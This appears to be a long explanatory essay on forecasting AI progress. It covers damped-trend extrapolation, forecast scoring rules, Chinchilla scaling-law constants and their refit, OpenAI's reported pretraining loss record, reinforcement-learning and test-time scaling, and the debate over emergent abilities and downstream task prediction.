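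Forecasts err in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than forecast, both by experts and with Moore's and Wright's laws. By contrast, Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

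### Shrinking the growth rate

Many forecasters deliberately project less growth than the recent trend implies. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a widely used way to do this, the damped trend. It multiplies the expected growth by a factor φ (phi), between 0 and 1, again in each period:

forecast after h periods = current level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

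With φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged, and with φ = 0 the forecast is flat. For values in between, growth fades and the forecast approaches a ceiling.

Damping has a large effect when applied to the logarithm of a time horizon. Suppose the horizon now doubles three times a year and the damping factor φ is 0.8 per year. The damped trend gives 2.4, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 doublings over the next five years, about eight in total, which multiplies the horizon by roughly 270. The undamped trend gives 15 doublings, which multiplies it by 32,768. After one year, the two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.5.

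Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from the first M competition, a contest organized by Spyros Makridakis in which forecasters predict the withheld final stretch of each series. Damping the trend reduced the method's average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. The reduction was larger in longer forecasts, with the error falling from 8.7% to 8.3% at one period ahead and from 24.8% to 21.7% at 18 periods ahead.

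Later contests mostly supported this. Gardner (2015) points out in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that the Theta method, which beat the damped trend in the third competition, is equivalent to a simple forecast that uses half the slope of the fitted line. The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) put damping growth rates first in their list.

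This may apply only weakly to AI. Damping helped in the 1985 test mainly because monthly and quarterly trends were erratic. Most yearly series in a subset of 111 had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series and did no better on them than the undamped version. A rival system that damped every series forecast values well below the data when the trend was strong. Gardner himself warns that the damped trend may forecast too little growth in such cases.

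An accelerating trend is even harder to forecast, because the standard method doesn't allow φ to exceed 1. Gardner and McKenzie considered larger values, which make growth increase, and called them "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. That caution is sensible when forecasting demand for thousands of spare parts, but anyone who damped METR's seven-month doubling trend in early 2025 was projecting slower growth when growth had already begun to speed up.

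There is also evidence on the other side. Stephen Schnaars reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets in *Megamistakes* (1989). According to Gardner, he found that most were too high, and that those based on accelerating growth had the largest errors. Computing is a counterexample, since Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long spans.

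J. Scott Armstrong, who spent decades compiling evidence-based forecasting principles, recommends damping a trend in four situations, all of which Gardner discusses. Two are when the series is unstable and when the trend runs against its known causes, such as rising output from an industry that is losing its funding. Armstrong and his co-authors also recommend damping when the forecast covers a longer period than the data, and when the short-term and long-term trends are inconsistent.

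The last two apply directly to AI. A five-year projection from the growth since 2024 extends further ahead than its data go back. Armstrong's advice to a forecaster choosing between the recent 3.6 months and the older seven would be to adjust the recent rate towards the older one. Gardner objects to both rules. He says he often has good reasons to expect growth for longer than his data go back, and knows of no evidence for damping towards a long-term trend. He also points out that a lasting change looks like a short-term departure at first. His objection seems right, but it doesn't help a forecaster identify which departures will last, and that depends on the causes of the growth.

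### Turning a trend into a claim that can fail

The claim that "AI doubles every four months" is almost impossible to disprove because it doesn't specify what doubles or when to check. A testable version would be "By 31 December 2027, METR will have measured a 50% time horizon of at least 350 hours for a public model, on the tasks it used in November 2026." A 27-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach roughly 350 hours by then. Specifying the tasks matters because METR's January revision changed some models' horizons by more than half. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with costs, since a television set from one decade isn't the same product as one from the next.

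The next step is to compare the claim with a simple benchmark. The usual benchmark is a forecast of no change, which here means 27 hours. That is easy to beat when something has grown for years, so a seven-month doubling, which gives about 100 hours, is a better benchmark. Gardner recommends the damped trend as the standard one. A complicated model adds nothing if it is no more accurate than these benchmarks. Averages of several methods are also worth including, since *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in that contest were combinations.

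The next test is a backtest, which can't show much for AI yet. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, then checked it against counts from 2014 to 2018. Every later count fell inside their intervals. They had 44 years of data for a four-year forecast. A five-year forecast of time horizons that can be scored today has to start in 2021 or earlier, when METR's chart has only its first few points. A backtest should also use the figures available at the time, but METR introduced the measure only in 2025.

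The scoring rule can change which forecast wins. Suppose METR's figure at the end of 2027 is 200 hours. Measured in hours, the 350-hour forecast is off by 150 and the 100-hour forecast by 100, so the 100-hour forecast wins. Measured in doublings, they are off by 0.8 and 1.0, so the 350-hour forecast wins. The error in hours is larger for a forecast that is double the actual figure than for one that is half of it, while the logarithmic error, which Nagy and colleagues used, is the same size for both. Forecasters should agree on the rule beforehand.

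A single-number forecast also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. The fourth M competition therefore asked for 95% intervals and scored them by a rule that Castle and colleagues describe. The score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. This total is then adjusted for how much the series normally moves, and a lower score is better.

Suppose one forecaster predicts between three and four doublings from 27 hours, and another predicts between one and five. If the result is 3.5 doublings, they score 1 and 4, and the first forecaster wins with the lower score. If the result is 200 hours, or 2.89 doublings, it falls just outside the narrow interval. The first forecaster's score rises to 1 + 40 × 0.11 = 5.4, and the second wins with 4. The rule penalizes both overconfidence and overly wide intervals, and forecasters do best on average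 by giving the interval they believe in.

A forecaster's 95% intervals are well calibrated if about one outcome in 20 falls outside them over many forecasts, so a single result can't show whether they are. Sarma and colleagues say that a basic weakness of AI forecasting is that too few forecasts have been resolved, and they recommend that independent institutions test the influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes. Long-range forecasts of other technologies show why such checks are useful. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed the breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked and judged the forecasts poor. It recommended paying less attention to scientific breakthroughs and more to technologies, such as computer chips, that had already been improving rapidly for decades.

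## What scaling laws predict about compute and loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates model size, amount of training text or training compute to loss, the model's average prediction error. Its chart has one of these inputs on the horizontal axis, where the trend lines so far have had dates. Scaling laws therefore measure something different from fixed-multiple projections, though people often cite them as the science behind such projections because both give straight lines on logarithmic charts.

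### From 2020 to Chinchilla

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that loss followed a power law. Multiplying model size, data or compute by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. When they used compute as efficiently as they knew how, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of only 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

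*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team recommended multiplying both by about 3.2.

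DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, but did better across a wide range of tests. The 2020 law was therefore accurate for the way models were being trained, but that way of training wasted compute.

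### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can be certain what name a novelist will give a new character. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error from the limited amount of training text.

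The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the model-size term is 0.083 and the text term is 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. These two terms are the reducible part of the loss and make up about an eighth of it.

Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a fixed budget forces a trade-off between a larger model and more text. The best split is where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and substituting this into the formula gives:

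reducible loss = constant × C^(−k), where k = αβ/(α + β)

With Hoffmann's constants, the exponent k is about 0.154, so ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.154, or 70%, of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute, and would lower Chinchilla's total loss by only about 6%.

### How much a refit changed

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues checked these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) by recovering the data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and fitting the formula again. The published constants fit the recovered data poorly, and their margins of error were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu's team estimated that such precision would require more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably used fewer than 500.

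The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which make k about 0.178. With these values, ten times the compute leaves 66% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, instead of 90 times under the earlier constants. The table starts from Chinchilla's compute and assumes the best split between model size and training data under each set of constants.

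| Compute | Loss with Hoffmann's constants | Loss with Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.930 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 1.859 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 1.808 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 1.773 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The forecasts differ by about 2% in the first row. But with a hundred times the compute, Hoffmann's constants predict a loss below the minimum that Besiroglu's constants allow for any amount of compute.

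The refit is more believable because, for Chinchilla's training compute, its constants imply an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind built. The optimum under Hoffmann's printed constants is 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which contradicts the paper's recommendation.

Both columns show diminishing returns. With Hoffmann's constants, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by less than 0.04. Each increase shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage. A forecaster who projects the same absolute improvement every year therefore has to assume that compute grows by a larger multiple every year.

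### No dates in the formula

The formula has no time term, so a forecaster who wants a date must assume how fast compute will grow. If compute doubles every 5.3 months, the rate O'Neill and colleagues listed for leading models, the reducible loss halves about every 34 months with Hoffmann's constants and about every 30 with Besiroglu's. If compute doubles once a year, each halving takes about six and a half years with Hoffmann's constants and about five and a half with Besiroglu's. The growth assumption affects the forecast more here than the choice between the two sets of constants.

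*Algorithmic progress in language models* shows what a version with dates looks like. With Y for the year, Y0 for a reference year, and a and b for two rates of improvement, it is:

L = E + A/(N^α × e^(a(Y − Y0))) + B/(D^β × e^(b(Y − Y0)))

As Y rises, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text reaches a lower loss, because methods have improved. The researchers estimated a and b from past models and assumed that both stay constant. This is another fixed-multiple projection, this time of efficiency, and the original scaling law does not support it.

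### One recipe, over one range

A scaling law's constants apply to one combination of model design, training method and text source. Changing any of these can move the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. By 2025, better text was worth as much as 12 times the compute, and better model recipes were worth 3.7 times. They compared the models on ten easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

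Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, and many techniques help more as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but three-quarters in a run of 10^25. Measuring such a technique only on small runs would underestimate its benefit in large ones, so the 3.7 for model recipes may be too low for large models.

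### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, so outsiders have had little chance to compare these laws with recent progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has gone through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

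Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half. The figures below are OpenAI's, and the probabilities are calculated from them.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
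|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |

All three values are far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69, but they don't contradict it. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, a different kind of text with its own floor.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted each model's loss against its release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. They fitted two straight segments with a break in February 2026, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

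### Why the law would have predicted a slowdown

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The reason is visible if the law is written as a speed. If compute grows at a continuous rate g, then

yearly fall in loss = k × g × (L − E)

The exponent k is fixed for a given training recipe. If the growth rate of compute, g, is also constant, the yearly fall in loss shrinks as the loss L approaches its floor E. For the yearly fall to become seven times as large, the logarithm of compute has to grow more than seven times as fast, or the recipe has to improve, or both.

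How large a change this was depends on the floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. Suppose the exponent of 0.154 also applies to OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company can check. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 is then equivalent to the following increases in compute with no change of recipe:

| Assumed floor E | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Equivalent increase in compute |
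|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 17 times |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 60 times |

The loss floor for real code can't be zero, and it is presumably below the 0.68 to 0.70 that OpenAI expects its models to reach. That still leaves a very wide range of possible floors. "Seven times faster" is a ratio between two slopes on a chart of loss, and it doesn't mean that compute or capability grew seven times faster.

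### A slow start or a fast finish

The old rate was unusually slow. GPT-4 reached a loss of 0.91 in March 2023, a drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the loss as about 0.904 for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 0.902 for o3, from April 2025. These models therefore improved on GPT-4 by less than 0.01 in two years. The first of METR's two segments averages the steep drop and the long flat stretch that followed.

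In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks that mostly public facts explain the break. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. By then it also had far more computing power than its earlier models had used, which allowed several increases in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

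OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. If the company was mainly catching up, the steep stretch should end once it has used its spare compute and stored-up ideas, but if automated research is becoming the main cause, the stretch could continue or get steeper. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether OpenAI moved along an old scaling law or found a better one.

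Part of the flat stretch could also come from how loss was measured. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 100 tokens and a newer one cuts it into 90. A model that predicts the whole file equally well has a loss of 0.90 per token with the first and 1.00 with the second. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore make progress look smaller than it was.

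The measured loss also depends on the text used to test the model. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from adjusting the amount of code in the training text. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has improved less on everything else.

According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the trend is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data. In the only outside result, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company can therefore reach losses well below GPT-4's on this test, but one model can't show when the trend turned.

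### Extrapolating the loss in either direction

Extending the old rate from o3 would have given a loss of about 0.87 by November 2026, and a scaling law with steady growth in compute would have given a slightly higher loss. Both projections would have been much too pessimistic, because OpenAI had reached 0.76.

The new rate can't last long either, even if AI research keeps speeding up. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would drop from 0.76 to zero in just under five years. A model with zero loss would predict every token of unfamiliar code with certainty, which OpenAI doesn't think is possible.

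Forecasts over shorter periods also depend on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from. OpenAI expects new capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026, but nearly three years at the earlier rate. At the average rate from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, roughly 0.04 a year, the same drop would take a year and a half.

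### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Scaling laws for pretraining leave out the later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed the difference between their scores of 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

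Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems follows a sigmoid in the compute spent on this stage:

R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^b)

R0 is the success rate before reinforcement learning, Rmax is the ceiling and Cmid is the compute that brings the model halfway from one to the other. The exponent b sets how steeply the curve rises. Take an imaginary model with R0 = 20%, Rmax = 60% and b = 1:

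| Compute as a multiple of Cmid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 60% |

The first two tenfold increases each add 16 percentage points, and the third adds about three. Such curves are useful for planning. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the early part of a run and successfully predicted the results out to 100,000 processor hours. But they found that some changes of method raise the ceiling, while others only help the model approach it sooner. So a curve fitted to today's method can't predict the ceiling of the next one, and levelling off on one set of problems doesn't mean models have stopped improving.

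The formula does contain a multiple, although not one that forecasters usually quote. Rearranging it gives:

(R − R0) / (Rmax − R) = (C/Cmid)^b

The left side is the improvement so far divided by the improvement still possible. Ten times the compute always multiplies this ratio by 10^b, as long as the method and the problems stay the same, but it doesn't multiply the success rate by a constant. Like the pretraining law, the equation doesn't include time as a variable.

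Each doubling of a model's thinking time, the amount of text it generates before it answers, usually adds about the same number of percentage points to its score. OpenAI published charts showing this pattern in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. Scores on a mathematics contest rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking time.

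In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues lengthened their model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its score on the same contest from 50% to 57%, but the gains levelled off after about six additions.

Longer reasoning can make a model's answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. The results rule out any single multiplier that converts reasoning time into success on every task, but they don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to expose them.

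## From lower loss to better task performance

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which is its average error per token, but most benchmarks score whole answers as right or wrong. A program can fail its tests because of one wrong line, even if every other line is correct. As loss falls steadily, some scores can therefore rise smoothly, while others stay near zero and then jump, and others don't change.

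### Fifty correct steps in a row

Suppose a task takes L steps of one token each, and a single wrong token spoils the answer. If p is the probability of getting one step right and mistakes are independent, then

probability of success = p^L = e^(−L × loss)

The two expressions are equal because loss is the negative logarithm of p. In the table, each imaginary model has half the loss of the one above it.

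| Loss per step | Success on 1 step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 88% | 29% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 94% | 54% |
| 0.00625 | 99% | 97% | 73% |

When the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, success on a single step rises by only four percentage points, but success on 50 steps rises from 8% to 54%. On a test of 100 fifty-step problems, the model with a loss of 0.2 would almost certainly score zero, and the model with a loss of 0.1 would score zero about half the time. Those two scores would give no basis for predicting the gains at lower losses. In practice, mistakes come in clusters, and models sometimes notice and fix them, so long tasks are probably easier than the formula implies.

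Loss can also fall without any gain on a given task, because it is an average over all kinds of text. A model that gets better at predicting legal boilerplate has a lower loss but may be no better at arithmetic.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 4% but one plausible wrong answer 5%. The larger model's loss on the right answer is lower, at 3.2 instead of 3.9, but it gets the question wrong.

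Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. One benchmark, ARC Challenge, consists of school science questions. For about 90% of them, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the wrong options, the correlation was that strong for only 40% of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

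### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In one of them, a set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters.

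Scores that stay flat as models grow may still rise at a larger scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without any major change of design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for choosing the right option. The p^L formula shows how an exact-match rule can turn steady progress into a jump.

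"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting wrong tokens instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, and performance then improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more problems also made the improvement smoother, because small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this doesn't reveal the model size at which scores will start to rise, and that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't the issue. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the "mirage" paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

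Later experiments found evidence for both gradual improvement and thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. On the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with continuous measures. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text.

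Random differences between training runs can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of the same models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that handled longer sums well and a group that handled them badly. A researcher who trains one model per size could therefore find a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model falls into.

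The dispute is only partly resolved. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps but not others. Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter in practice. Someone who needs all 50 steps right gets little from a model that manages 45, so for them the sudden rise in the last column of the table is a real improvement. A smoother measure gives them earlier warning if someone tracks it and knows how it translates into finished tasks.

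### Forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately from models trained with roughly 10,000 times less compute.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with roughly 1,000 times less compute. It registered these forecasts before training ended. The formula was

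average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. The fifty-step example has the same form. In it, −log(success) equals L times the loss, so if either follows a power law, the other does too.

The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. When small models almost never solve a problem, their pass rate on it is too unreliable to extrapolate. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecast was almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

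The forecasts covered an enormous range of compute, but OpenAI made them itself, for a training recipe it had designed to scale predictably. Outsiders couldn't repeat them, because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data. Extrapolation would also have failed on one task in the report, hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

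### Averages and single tasks

Loss can apparently be extrapolated further than benchmark scores. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of a large run from experiments that used 300 times less compute. They also predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, but from experiments that used only 20 times less compute. Fitting the scaling law for scores took about ten times as much processor time as fitting the one for loss.

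Averages are easier to predict partly because random errors cancel. If 16 scores are each typically off their curves by four points, independently of one another, their average is typically off by one point. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores on individual tasks vary considerably between saved versions of the same model, especially when the model is small.

Averaging also hides jumps that happen at different amounts of compute. If ten tasks each go from 0% to 100% at a different amount, the average climbs in steps of ten points, which looks fairly smooth, but you can't tell from a forecast of 60% which six tasks the model will solve. If scores on several tasks start rising sharply together, as they did on four tasks in the experiments by Du and colleagues, their average will jump too.

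The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one small model had scored ten points above chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

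They also found that details of an experiment, such as the text used to measure loss, could reverse its conclusion. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure loss on some common text. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to do better at a given loss than models trained on C4, another collection of web text. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed better.

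Two studies that used the same training text and tasks also found clearly different trends on three of the ten tasks that both covered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. One study found no trend on the reading test BoolQ, but only because its models' losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

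The 39% is the share of tasks whose results fit one family of simple curves, in one set of fairly small models. It doesn't measure how far off a forecast would be. A task with a sudden jump counts as unpredictable even if an S-curve fits its results well after the fact. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and think better techniques might help.

Some irregular trends may come from poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models under many combinations of settings. They could see no reliable scaling law, even for loss, after trying 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they had an accurate one after trying 256. They still advise against relying on the exact numbers from such small models, because extrapolation magnifies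 small errors.

### Newer methods

Apple researchers replied to the claim of unreliability with 130 training runs. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted scores directly from compute with a formula of the kind OpenAI had used:

−log(score) = A / C^α

A and α are constants they fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that random guessing scores zero.

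When fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The error ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting loss first and then converting it into a score was less accurate, because the errors of the two steps add up. A more flexible curve had an average error of 2.5 points.

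These results are good evidence that single scores can be predictable under easy conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and the ratio of text to model size fixed, and fitted the curves only to scores at least five points above chance. That cutoff leaves out the flat stretch before a jump, which is the hardest part to forecast from.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network. The network takes data from the first fifth of a training run, including the probabilities the language model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual S-curve, which converts loss into a score, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

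A version of the network given only past scores, without the loss, still beat the S-curve on nine of the ten benchmarks listed separately. Having each run's early scores partly explains its lead. But the full network, which also used the probabilities of individual tokens, did better still, so those probabilities contain useful information that the average loss omits. Standard formulas also had about four times their usual error on families of models with different designs and training data.

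Another approach uses existing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 public models and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores. Curves fitted to the 47 weaker models accurately predicted several supposedly emergent abilities in the 30 stronger ones. The researchers also published forecasts in May 2024, which held up when they checked them against 20 newer models that September.

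In a separate test, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of much weaker models. The method needs a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the model must already exist. It is useful for estimating how a model with given scores will do on a harder test, but it doesn't predict when such a model will arrive. When they used training compute in place of the three factors, the predictions were much worse, because some model families perform far better than others with the same compute.

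### When the recipe changes

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the link between compute and scores holds over time. They used about 7,000 model versions, most of them trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted this upper limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually about three months later.

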